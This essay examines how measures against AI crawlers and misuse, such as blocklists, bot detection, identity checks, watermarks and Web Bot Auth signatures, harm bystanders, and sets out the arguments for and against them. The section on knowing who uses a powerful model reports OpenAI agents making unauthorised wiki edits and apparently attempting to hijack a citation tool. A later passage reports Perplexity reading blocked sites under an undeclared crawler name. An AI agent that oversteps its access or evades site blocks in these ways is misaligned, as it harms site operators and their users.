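# When protective measures against AI create harms of their own

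## The measures and the harms they can cause

Websites, AI companies and governments try to protect themselves and the public against AI by blocking programs that collect web pages, testing whether visitors are human, checking identity documents, labeling generated content and limiting who may use a model. These measures can also deprive people who pose no threat of access to a page, control over their personal data, or the freedom to read without being watched. In early 2025, for example, high-volume programs were straining Chris Siebenmann's blog at the University of Toronto, apparently in part to gather text for training language models. Many of them identified themselves as old versions of the Chrome browser, so Siebenmann tried to block every visitor that did so. Blocked visitors saw a notice, *You're using a suspiciously old browser* (2025), instead of the article. It invites anyone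 with a current browser to email Siebenmann, but readers have to work out the address themselves. Even the newest version of Vivaldi, a less common browser that can present itself as Chrome, might trigger the block until its user changed a setting.

A second-order harm is a harm caused by a protective measure, as distinct from the harm the measure is meant to prevent. The person affected may experience the same thing either way. Panitch (2025) reports in *Library IT vs. the AI bots* that in December 2024 the online library catalogue of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received so much traffic that it periodically shut out students and staff. The traffic caused that harm directly. If a filter had instead blocked some of those students and staff as suspected bots, they would have lost the same access, but the harm would have been second-order.

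Calling a harm second-order does not determine who is to blame for it. Tanu I and Corinne Cath (2025), in *Creepy AI Crawlers Are Turning the Internet into a Haunted House*, count the paywalls that publishers put up against AI companies among the harms caused by those companies' crawlers. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but publishers still chose to put up paywalls that readers also encounter.

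Security researchers had worked on the general problem before the current wave of AI crawlers. In *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (2019), Chua, Parkin and colleagues sorted such harms by how they arise. A measure may push a threat elsewhere, encourage careless habits, create extra work, be open to abuse, misclassify people, provoke more of the behaviour it targets, or interfere with another measure. They accept that a measure's benefit may outweigh its harm, but they worry that a harm nobody anticipated will never be weighed. Second-order harm is a slightly broader idea, because it also covers harms that the operator foresaw and accepted.

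### Five families of measure

Some measures keep AI crawlers off websites. These programs fetch web pages automatically, to train an AI model or to answer its users' questions. A website can state which crawlers may visit in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. The IETF's technical standard for the file, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, describes these as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor". Sites can also refuse the connection. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time do this by default for AI bots that are not on an approved list. Sites can also put up a login wall, which makes readers create or use an account to see a page that was once open.

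Bot detection software uses a visitor's connection, browser and behaviour to decide whether the visitor is a person or a program. Much of it relies on the browser fingerprint, a set of browser and device details, such as screen size and installed fonts, that together can single out one visitor without a cookie. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes how Turnstile, a checker made by the internet company Cloudflare, analyses such details silently. Cloudflare put Turnstile's total at 7.6 billion challenges a day in February 2026. Some systems also request device attestation, a cryptographic statement from a phone or computer that it is genuine and runs approved software.

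Identity verification checks who a person is, usually with a photo of a government document and a live selfie. A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real, unique person, and it is designed not to reveal who that person is.

Other measures aim to show how content was made. A watermark is a hidden signal in generated text, images or sound that software can detect. Content credentials are signed records attached to a file that show how it was made and sometimes who made it. C2PA is the open standard for them. Platforms can scan uploads for either, or run software that estimates from the content alone whether a machine produced it.

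The remaining group of measures restricts the AI models themselves. A developer may screen what users type, train a model to refuse certain requests, or reserve its most capable version for approved organisations. These restrictions can also block lawful users, such as a security researcher whose question resembles an attacker's.

Some of the best evidence about these measures comes from age checks, which governments require to keep minors away from pornography or social media. Age checks may use the same document photos and selfies as checks aimed at AI, but for a different purpose. Much the same things probably happen to a document photo after either kind of check, but the number of people who refuse the check or find a way around it may well differ. Later sections identify findings that come from age checks.

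### Lost access, lost privacy and surveillance

The loss matters more to the person harmed than how it came about, and there are three kinds of loss.

The most obvious harm is lost access. Siebenmann's blocked reader cannot read the article. Chua and colleagues mention that strict identity checks can keep people without documents from services they need. People who never visit a site can also lose access to its content. Karl Bode reported in June 2026 on Techdirt, a technology policy site, that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access. The Archive is a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages, and major publishers had begun to block it because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its collection. Someone who looks for a deleted story about a town council in ten years may find no copy.

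Lost privacy means that a person has to hand over data once to get access. In early 2024 the technology publication 404 Media began to ask readers for an email address. Its founders wrote in *We Need Your Email Address* that this had, for the moment, stopped bots from copying and republishing their articles, and they acknowledged that a mailing list also brings in paying subscribers. Chua and colleagues describe a greater loss of privacy on dating sites that verify members through their social media accounts. The dating site learns the member's public identity, and the social network may learn something about the member's sexuality. People may also have to hand over data to appeal a block. In November 2025 Siebenmann put up another notice, *You're using a browser from a cloud provider network*, for visitors connecting from networks that host servers. A real person blocked by mistake has to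 send in an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and details of the browser.

A single measure can cause both a one-time loss of privacy and surveillance, which is continuing observation. A login wall takes an email address once, but it also lets the site tie everything the reader opens afterwards to one account. When Reddit decided to require a login for the old version of its site, a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit* listed as one advantage that every malicious request would now carry an account ID, but every harmless request will carry one too. Google's latest bot-detection platform covers a longer stretch of activity. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes silent background checks for most users and a single view of risk from registration and login through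 to payment and checkout. Shops have good reasons to want that view, since fraud often unfolds over several steps, but customers have no obvious moment at which to notice that they are being observed.

Data that a person gave once can cause harm later through function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes other than the one that originally justified it. Chua and colleagues give the example of companies selling advertisers the identity details that people supplied for verification.

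### Harm by failure and harm by design

Any of these losses can occur because a measure fails or because it works as intended. Failures include breaches, in which outsiders get hold of stored identity documents, and false positives, in which the measure wrongly treats a legitimate person, request or file as a threat. Better security and better accuracy reduce these failures. But a login wall that never leaks an address or misjudges a reader still ends anonymous reading, because it requires readers to identify themselves. This is harm by design, which better accuracy does not reduce.

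A measure can cause harm even when it works as designed, as an example from outside AI shows. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) discusses refugee camps where people scan their irises to receive food and cash. Even if the scans work as promised, stopping people from registering twice and speeding up the queue, they leave behind a database of identifiers that vulnerable people can never change. Woodruff and colleagues point out that a lower-tech method, such as a code, might have done the job at less risk. Fixing harm by design therefore usually means choosing a different measure, or none, rather than building a better version of the same one, as one would after a failure.

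Harms from a measure's errors are not always easy to separate from harms it causes when it works as designed. One way to tell them apart is to ask who would still be worse off if the measure followed its own rules perfectly. Siebenmann's notice about old browsers affects people in both groups. Readers with a current browser are shown it by mistake, and Siebenmann offers to hear from them. Readers who do run an old copy of Chrome, perhaps because their computer cannot run a newer one, get no such offer, because the rule has identified their browser correctly. They are still false positives, since the rule is meant to stop crawlers, but the operator could foresee that it would affect them.

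When Google's platform flags a visitor as suspicious, it can ask that person to scan a QR code with a phone. An Android phone passes only if it runs a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's own background software. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that phones with GrapheneOS, a version of Android that comes without that software, fail by default. The check is right about the phone's software but fails a human user. Such false positives resemble harm by design because they last until someone changes the rule.

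### Who bears the cost

Protective measures often harm people who are neither the attacker nor the party being protected, partly because no measure can detect intentions. Measures instead rely on traits that tend to accompany a threat, such as an old browser, a connection from a cloud provider or a missing document, and honest people have those traits too. Some of the traits are very broad, such as the region a connection comes from. Lyrasis' *Problem statement* lists blocking entire regions that send unusual amounts of bot traffic among the defences that libraries and archives use, and warns that this can block legitimate traffic as well.

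Attackers also have more reason to adapt than bystanders do. Lyrasis notes that when an institution blocks one set of IP addresses, many harvesters reappear on others. A student in a blocked region has no spare addresses to switch to and may not know that a block exists. Institutions quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025) feared that restrictions would turn away the users they wanted more effectively than they stopped the bots. They had not measured this effect, but their reasoning holds wherever the people running the bots are persistent and ordinary visitors are only mildly interested.

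Incentives make this worse, because the site owner who chooses a measure benefits from it while other people bear the burden, which economists call an externality. Chua and colleagues add that the owner may never learn of the harm, because people who can no longer use a service drop out of the figures the owner would use to notice them. An owner who does find out may have little reason to win them back. The problem varies by case. A student who sits through a human check so that the library catalogue stays online also benefits from the check, and may think it fair. An adult who photographs a passport under a law that protects children bears a burden for someone else's safety, and so does the owner of a GrapheneOS phone whom a shop turns away to protect itself from fraud.

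### Three positions

People who agree that these harms exist disagree about what to conclude from them. Some hold that the measures are needed because crawlers, fraud and misuse would do more damage without them than the measures do. Others hold that the measures harm the wrong people. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) that barriers against AI also close off the open internet that everyone else relies on. A third group holds that better design removes most of the harm, because a check can establish the one fact it needs without identifying, tracking or excluding the people who go through it.

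## The case that the measures are needed

People who defend protective measures usually start with the problems at sites that lack them. The people who run library catalogues, museum collections and Wikipedia have dealt with many such problems.

### Sites under load

The broadest account from cultural institutions comes from the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works on open online collections (GLAM stands for galleries, libraries, archives and museums). *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports on a short survey the lab sent in April 2025 to mailing lists for people who run such collections. Forty-three institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania replied, from national libraries to small community organisations, and the lab followed up with nine live interviews and eight by email. Thirty-nine of the 43 had recently seen their traffic rise. Of those,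 27 attributed the rise at least partly to bots collecting AI training data, and another seven thought bots might be contributing.

These numbers do not give a rate for the whole sector. Weinberg acknowledges that people with a bot problem are more likely to answer a survey about bots. Weinberg also calls attributing traffic more art than science, because many bots hide what they are. Few institutions were counting bots before something broke. One institution first reported a million visits for March 2025, then filtered out the suspected bots and cut the figure to 125,000. Some respondents had bots on their sites and noticed no ill effects.

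The interviews make clearer than the counts why the others felt they had to act. A search engine's crawler typically visits a few times a month. The bots that respondents blamed on AI training arrive in bursts, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of IP addresses, and try to download every version of every image while following every link at once. One respondent estimated that this amounted to a denial-of-service attack of about three minutes every day. Another could not reach the site's own administrative login page. At the University of North Carolina, where crawlers caused a catalogue outage in December 2024, staff counted about 15 searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in all of November. On December 4 there were 11,329, from thousands of addresses.

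Nobody seems to have meant any harm. "If they wanted us dead, we'd be dead," one respondent told the lab. But operators cannot wait for indifferent people to become considerate. Asking bots to stay away had mostly failed, since respondents found that many AI bots ignored robots.txt. By the time of the survey, 32 of the 43 institutions were taking active measures. Some blocked every visitor from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil, knowing that this shut out real people too. The obvious alternative is extra server capacity, but it costs money, and one company that hosts collections had already raised its fees by 10 percent.

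The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has firmer figures because it can measure its own network. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the foundation keeps copies of recently read articles in data centres close to readers. A request for a page that nobody has opened lately has to go to a core data centre, which is much more expensive. Crawlers request all the pages, not just those that human readers tend to open, so more of their requests go to a core data centre. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. If the two shares are comparable, a page view by a bot generates roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a page view by a person.

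Crawlers also use up the spare capacity that Wikimedia keeps for busy days. The bandwidth used to download images and video grew by 50 percent from January 2024, largely because of programs collecting pictures for AI models. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, English Wikipedia's page about him drew more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But quite a few people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate, which doubled network traffic. Some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Human viewers caused the surge, but crawlers had left the network with less spare capacity to handle it.

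A notice from March 2026, copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), still calls the load unsustainable. About a third of the requests to Wikimedia's APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch data, came from programs that did not identify themselves. The foundation therefore announced low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for programs that identify themselves. Bots that a wiki's volunteers have approved are exempt, though the notice acknowledges that the limits may affect a few other community tools.

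In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had visited millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports Wikimedia's view that this traffic came from "rogue" OpenAI agents and seemed to have triggered a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service, a tool for searching its database of facts. The foundation was "deeply concerned" about the effect of such agents on platforms like its own, according to Holt's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026).

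An organisation the size of Wikimedia can at least assign engineers to the problem. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) points out that many open-source software projects struggle with the same crawlers, and that lawsuits, which some companies have turned to, are not a practical option for them. A volunteer who maintains a project's website may realistically have to choose between a check that annoys visitors and no website.

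### The broken exchange

Publishers also argue that AI companies take their pages and send back almost no visitors, a complaint that would remain even if crawlers put no strain on their servers. For most of the web's history, sites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent back visitors, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. No law or protocol required this arrangement, but it suited both sides.

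The usual evidence is the crawl-to-referral ratio, which Cloudflare has published since July 2025. It divides the number of pages a company's crawlers request from websites by the number of visits the company's services send to them. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects the figures with their dates. The ratio for conventional search is about five. Anthropic's was 286,000 in January 2025, about 70,900 in one week of June 2025 and 38,000 in July, and by July 2026 it had fallen below 2,000. OpenAI's fell from about 1,100 in mid-2025 to the high hundreds a year later, while that of the AI search company Perplexity stayed near 190.

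Older figures still circulate. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, June 2026) cites 73,000 pages per visit for Anthropic, which is correct for mid-2025 but more than 35 times the figure for July 2026. Some of the fall may reflect a change in what is counted, because it came as Anthropic split its traffic among crawlers with separate purposes. Clicks from phone apps often carry no record of where they came from, which can make the ratio look worse than it is. Cloudflare also sells the tools that block crawlers. Even so, a company that fetches several hundred pages for each visitor it sends gives websites far less in return than a search engine that fetches five. The paper opposes blanket blocking of AI agents, but it too describes the old exchange of content for visitors as broken.

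The ratio does not measure how many readers a publisher has lost. A crawler that gathers training data sends no visitors by design, and people would not necessarily have read the pages it copies. Better evidence comes from what people do when a search engine answers them directly. Chowdhury cites a study by the Pew Research Center, which recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits where an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent where none did. They clicked a source named in the summary 1 percent of the time. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them mostly for questions that need only a short answer.

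University of Washington researchers found that AI Overviews, Google's name for these summaries, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). Google disputes the metric. A 5 percent loss is worrying, but it is much smaller than a ratio in the thousands might suggest. Total human visits fell too, by about 8 percent in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, according to heise online's article *Wikipedia*. That figure came after the Wikimedia Foundation discovered that many apparent readers were bots built to pass for people.

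Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it needs visitors because its future editors and donors come from its readers, as Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation by two of the foundation's staff. The foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 describes the fall in page views and the rise in bot traffic as a lasting structural shift (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue that donors have been unwittingly subsidising the training of commercial models, because small donations pay for the servers. They would have AI companies pay a levy for heavy use, and they do not regard that as closing off the commons so long as the terms are public and Wikipedia's community has a say in them. On this view, a barrier that stops a company from taking content for free also gives the site something to negotiate with.

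The best evidence that publishers are losing readers concerns Google, which is also the company they would lose the most by blocking. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI products, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google search. Chowdhury reports Cloudflare's estimate that Google supplies roughly 88 percent of referral traffic. Publishers therefore mostly block other companies' crawlers.

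Those blocks do at least seem to do publishers little harm. Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default in its website plugin since 2024. It compared traffic across more than 6,000 sites from June 2024 to May 2025 and found no significant difference between sites that blocked and sites that did not, according to Griffin's *Why we still recommend blocking AI crawlers*. Raptive has a commercial interest in the result, and its blocks work only if crawler operators choose to obey robots.txt. The result is reassuring for publishers who fear losing visitors, but it is not evidence that blocking brings lost visitors back.

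### Knowing who uses a powerful model

AI developers and governments worry more about what people do with a finished model than about what crawlers take. They argue for identity checks because other safeguards can't always tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. For example, someone may ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of server software and write code that exploits it. The request could come from the company that runs the server, which wants to fix the flaw, or from someone who plans to break in, and both can use exactly the same words. A filter that reads only the words has to refuse both or help both, and either mistake does more harm as models get better at this work. Knowing who is asking may be enough to tell them apart.

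Recent events make the worry about hacking hard to dismiss. Wikimedia found that the rogue OpenAI agents, besides generating heavy traffic, edited wikis without authorisation. Some of their edits to a citation tool were probably an attempt to hijack it, Business Standard reports. Malicious activity also reached the foundation's note-taking service. Software that can attempt this unprompted could presumably attempt it for a customer who asked. But the episode is weak support for identity checks in particular, because there is no sign that a malicious customer was behind the agents, and a photo of a customer's passport would probably not have stopped them.

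Identity checks have a clearer purpose when the same person keeps coming back. A developer can close the account of someone caught using a model for fraud, but if a new account needs only an email address, that person can return within minutes. A document and a matching face are harder to replace. They also let a developer notice that several accounts belong to one person, which matters when somebody splits a harmful project into pieces that look innocent separately. Anthropic and OpenAI both verify the identity of some of their users. Defenders of these checks can accept that a determined criminal will borrow or buy a document, because the checks still make each return harder and many abusers are not very determined.

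The law also pushes companies to verify their users. Sanctions forbid companies to serve certain people and organisations, which is hard to comply with if a company does not know who its customers are. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not require them to collect identity documents, but a developer that has to show regulators what it did about misuse may find a record of verified users easier to defend than a promise that its filters work. Governments also want to be able to trace an attack after it happens, which worries people who do not want a record kept of what they asked an AI system.

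If a developer cannot tell its users apart, its remaining options are to weaken the model for everyone or withhold it, so supporters of identity checks see them as a way to widen access. For example, a hospital's security team could use a capable model that developers could not sensibly offer to anonymous users. This argument is good when the developer would otherwise withhold the model, but much weaker when the developer would have released it anyway and only added the check later.

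### Marking what machines make

Supporters of watermarks and content credentials see them as a defense against fraud and deception. A deepfake is a fabricated image, recording or video of a real person, and cheap tools can now imitate a relative's voice on the telephone or a colleague's face in a meeting. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. People could once treat a familiar face or voice as fairly good evidence of who was speaking, and they have no quick substitute. Platforms could label fakes before they spread if generators marked their output, and newspapers could show that their pictures were real if cameras signed genuine footage. Criminals can choose tools that leave no mark, but supporters answer that many people who make misleading images use whatever popular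 tool is at hand, so marks on the popular tools would still catch a lot.

### What the argument needs

These groups want different things, but they all argue that doing nothing also harms people. Collections go offline, small sites close or move behind paywalls, fraud spreads, and developers hold back capabilities that honest people could use. These losses are easier to overlook than a login page because nobody in particular imposes them. The groups conclude that a few seconds of inconvenience, or even a document check, is justified if the service would otherwise get worse or disappear.

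Some critics of the measures agree that crawlers do serious damage but reject particular defences against them. In Techdirt's *Tackling The AI Bots That Threaten To Overwhelm The Open Web*, the open-web campaigner Glyn Moody warns that AI companies' harvesting could hobble access for everyone else, but also calls putting collections behind a login a terrible move for the open web. Supporters of a measure therefore also have to show that it works, that it does little harm, and that nothing milder would be enough. The accounts above leave all three points partly open, and later sections examine them for each kind of measure.

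Most of the evidence so far is about how bad the problem is, not whether the measures solve it. Several of Weinberg's respondents saw clear improvements after adopting commercial bot protection, but some could not independently verify the provider's figures. It is also unclear how well blocking will keep working as crawlers adapt. Justifying identity checks would require showing that banned users stay away, or at least return less often, and the reasoning about prices and inconvenience does not show that by itself.

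The claim that the measures do little harm depends on whose harm we count. Griffin's comparison measured visits to the sites that did the blocking. It would have missed a researcher whose harmless crawler stopped working, or a reader who later found no archived copy. Similarly, "a few seconds of friction" describes the check only for people who pass it. The argument may still hold if few people fail, but, as Chua and colleagues warned, a site's own figures leave out the people it has turned away.

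Wikimedia's own volunteers pressed hardest on whether something milder would do. When the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted the foundation's post, an editor called HaeB pointed out in a comment that people who want Wikipedia's text in bulk have long been able to download it as a single large file, which reduces the load on the servers. No such public file had existed for Wikimedia's images for more than a decade, though images were driving much of the new demand, so a company that wanted to collect them responsibly had no approved way to do it. HaeB also worried about the right to copy the whole project and start again elsewhere, which protects volunteers if they ever lose faith in the foundation.

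Birgit Müller, who co-wrote the post, replied that bulk files might well help researchers and developers but would not necessarily satisfy the companies. She suggested that companies collecting from the whole web prefer one tool that works everywhere to a special arrangement with each site. The foundation also saw bots scraping material that was already available in bulk or through its paid service. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and I conclude that a site should offer a milder option, such as bulk files, and can then justify limits on those who refuse it.

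## The case that the measures harm the wrong people

Most critics of these measures agree that crawlers knock sites offline and that publishers are losing income. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has struggled with bot traffic itself and draws on that experience when it advises other site operators. The critics object that login walls, blocklists and identity requirements stop many visitors who never overloaded a server or trained a model. They also argue that anonymity is worth protecting for its own sake, that sites will find new uses for these checks once they exist, and that a few large companies will end up running them.

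### Who can adapt

Crawlers collect training data for AI, but the researcher Shayne Longpre points out in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* that search engines, travel listings, security monitoring, accessibility tools and historical archives rely on them too. Longpre fears that websites defending themselves against AI will put up logins, paywalls and tolls that also stop these other crawlers.

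Mike Masnick's Techdirt article gives the example of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published free archives of the web for more than a decade. Researchers have used them to study the spread of misinformation, among other things, and AI companies have used them to train models. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself, so it is easy to block, and it can no longer archive large parts of the web accurately. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser avoids that kind of block. Masnick expects Google, Microsoft and Meta to pay for access through licensing deals, which a university researcher or a small company cannot afford.

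Readers can lose access as well. Masnick uses an AI editing tool called Lex to compare drafts with the articles they cite, but Lex won't open stories from the *New York Times* or NBC News, presumably because of publishers' lawsuits. Masnick wants the tool to read one page for one person, which is very different from copying a whole site to train a model. But sites often can't tell the difference. According to Cloudflare, publishers don't know whether a page read by an AI agent will go into one private report or into a model that serves a million people.

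Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, blames the AI companies for this mistrust. In *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer*, a reply to Masnick, Heer describes testing Perplexity after another blogger found that it was reading blocked sites under an undeclared name. Its summaries were hours or days out of date, which suggested that Perplexity had not fetched the pages when a user asked. Perplexity's chief executive blamed an outside crawler and denied wrongdoing.

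The argument about cost is therefore much stronger against broad barriers than against narrow ones. A site that blocks a single company's training crawler has little effect on anyone else, whereas a login wall, or a block on every unfamiliar program, affects archivists and readers who have no licence. Not all wealthy companies get around barriers, either. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to honour a single robots.txt entry as an opt-out from AI training. The entry governs what companies do with a page, not whether a bot may fetch it, so if the companies keep their word, a publisher could refuse training and still let archives in. Crawlers that ignore robots.txt would carry on.

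### Anonymous reading and anonymous research

Critics want to protect both anonymous reading, which login walls end, and the use of programs to read sites without revealing who sent them. EFF cites The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. Its crawlers identified as ordinary Firefox browsers so that Amazon would return the results a shopper would see. ProPublica, another nonprofit newsroom, simulated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products. An openly labeled research bot might have received different pages, or none. Companies also retaliate against this kind of research. Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who had used automated tools to study misinformation there, and demanded that they take down published work.

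Two bills would make this kind of research riskier. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) quotes the federal one, which members of the House introduced in July 2026. The bill would forbid anyone to use a "stealth bot", one that hides its identity or purpose, in a way reasonably likely to burden a site's "technical or commercial operation". It would also forbid disguising a bot as a human for use with generative AI. A Senate version followed in November with the support of 131 organisations, according to *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (News/Media Alliance, 2026). New York's legislature has passed a bill that covers only news sites. It would let a publisher obtain a subpoena for the identity of a crawler's operator without showing any harm, and EFF joined 18 civil society groups in asking the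 governor to veto it.

*Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) compares such laws with one that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which required people to identify themselves before the Post Office would deliver certain political publications. It also points out that identity is a poor guide to harm, since a company that gave its name and then sent a news site 10,000 requests a minute would comply with the New York bill.

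Some of their examples are weaker than they suggest. The *Wall Street Journal* used automated collection to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by government employees, but that project did not obviously require secrecy. They also suggest that New York's bill would outlaw anonymous investigations of technology companies, such as The Markup's. By their own account, though, the bill applies only to news sites, and Amazon is not one. The federal bill threatens that work more, because nobody has defined a burden on "commercial operation" and a small newsroom may not want to be the test case.

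*Lamont* also restrains only the government, so it bears on the two bills but not on a private site that turns away unnamed programs. The case for anonymity is good where a law would expose people who have harmed nobody. It is much weaker for the operator of a crawler that sends millions of requests, because someone else pays to handle that traffic while the operator stays unknown.

### A signature for bots

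The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, is now arguing over a system that could identify bots without any new law. Its name is Web Bot Auth. Sites have traditionally recognised a bot by the name it sends, which any program can copy, or by its IP address, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign. Cloudflare proposed a replacement in May 2025, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works:

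1. The bot's operator creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on a web domain it controls.
2. Each time the bot requests a page, it uses the private key to sign the request. The signature covers at least the domain of the site it is visiting, and the request also carries an expiry time and a pointer to the public key.
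3. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Without the private key, an impostor cannot produce a valid one.
4. The site now has a reliable name for the bot, and can use it to count requests, slow the bot down, let it in, block it or charge it.

A valid signature shows who controls the key, but not that the bot will behave, and it gives no information about bots that do not sign. If someone steals a key, the operator can only remove it from the published list and wait for each site to notice the change.

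EFF accepts that protecting sites from overly aggressive bots is a good aim, but it objects that a site able to recognise every signed bot can admit a short approved list and refuse everyone else, including competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. The site would then have a veto over who may use automated tools on its public pages. Sites can already block people, but an operator who wants to block a particular researcher today has to guess which requests are theirs. If signing became a condition of entry, the researcher would have to identify themselves to get in.

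The organisers have answered some of these concerns. The IETF's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, excludes reputation tracking for bots and techniques for telling unsigned bots from people from the group's scope. It also commits the group to providing guidance on how the system affects the openness of the web. Nottingham's slides for an IETF meeting in Madrid, also titled *Web Bot Auth*, include the constraint that ordinary browsers should keep working without changes. An early *DRAFT Charter* ruled out new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers, but the approved version only commits the group to taking care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

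Mark Nottingham, who drafted the request to set up the group, gives a fair account of the dispute in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026), which reviews the reasons a site might want signatures. A site can stop a bot that makes too many requests without knowing who runs it, provided the site judges bots by what they do. Here Nottingham concedes a good part of EFF's case, since preventing overload is the most sympathetic reason for the project. The disputed use is controlling which bots may enter. Nottingham acknowledges that a standard could lead to a web on which every bot has to sign, which would make it harder to launch new ones, but also notes that some bots have disproportionate power over sites.

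Nottingham's best reply is that signatures would help small operators. A small archive that rents a cloud server loses any trust its IP address has earned when it changes servers, and it can be blocked because another user of the same address misbehaves. With a signature, the archive would keep the same identity when it moved. Google and OpenAI need this less because they are large enough that sites will make some effort to recognise them.

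### New uses for a checkpoint

Signatures quickly acquired new uses. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare added them to its verified bots programme and began a trial that let sites charge crawlers for each page. Rijo does not think the timing was a coincidence, because a site has to identify a crawler before it can charge it. By October, Visa and Mastercard were working with Cloudflare on systems that used the same technology for AI agents that shop on a customer's behalf. EFF's campaigners said in June 2026 that they had fended off some of the most dangerous proposals, but the working group adopted the signing protocol on 1 September.

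This is a weaker example of function creep than it first looks. The charter lists access control among the reasons for the work, so it wasn't added later, and many people would welcome a signature that helps a shopper's agent pay. The critics are right that a general-purpose identifier will be used for more than protecting servers, but they still have to show that a particular new use is harmful. For bots, the use to worry about is the closed list. The risk is greater for people, because they can't replace their faces the way an operator can replace a signing key. A later section covers what happens to identity documents after a check.

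### A few gatekeepers

The protocol does not require a central authority. Each operator publishes its key on its own domain, and any site can check it. In most deployments, however, the check is done by a reverse proxy, a service that stands between a website and its visitors. Cloudflare has more than 80 percent of the market for such services, and about 20 percent of all websites use it, according to web surveys cited by Tech Policy Press. Cloudflare also requires operators to register their keys with it before it treats their bots as verified. A small archive can therefore depend on one company's approval even when the standard is open and well designed.

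Cloudflare and Google also have a lot of influence over the rules. Meunier and Major (2026), who wrote the protocol, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, work for the two companies. In June 2026 Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed another Cloudflare protocol, PACT, which is meant to establish trust in AI agents, as Montti (2026) reported in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*. Masnick worries mainly about money. Techdirt's 80,000 articles are worth very little to a model trained on billions of documents, so charging for each page would earn most publishers almost nothing, while the company that collects the fees could do well. Masnick adds that bodies set up to collect licence fees have a long history of corruption, though there is no sign of that at Cloudflare.

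This is probably the critics' strongest argument, but most of the concentration predates signatures. Cloudflare already decides which visitors look human on millions of sites, and a wrongly blocked bot has little recourse under the existing methods either. Signatures could help small bots by letting them prove who they are, but they would make things worse if sites began to refuse all unsigned programs by default. That is plausible, since Reuters and Time already turn away AI bots that are not on an approved list.

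### What the critics would do instead

EFF recommends measures that address server load regardless of who is visiting. A site can cache its pages, storing finished copies so that the server does not have to build each one again. It can convert pages to static files that need no database. It can also limit how many requests a source may make. EFF warns operators to think carefully before they use CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles or browser fingerprinting, all of which reduce privacy or convenience. It would also like shared suppliers of web data, so that each AI company doesn't have to scrape every site itself.

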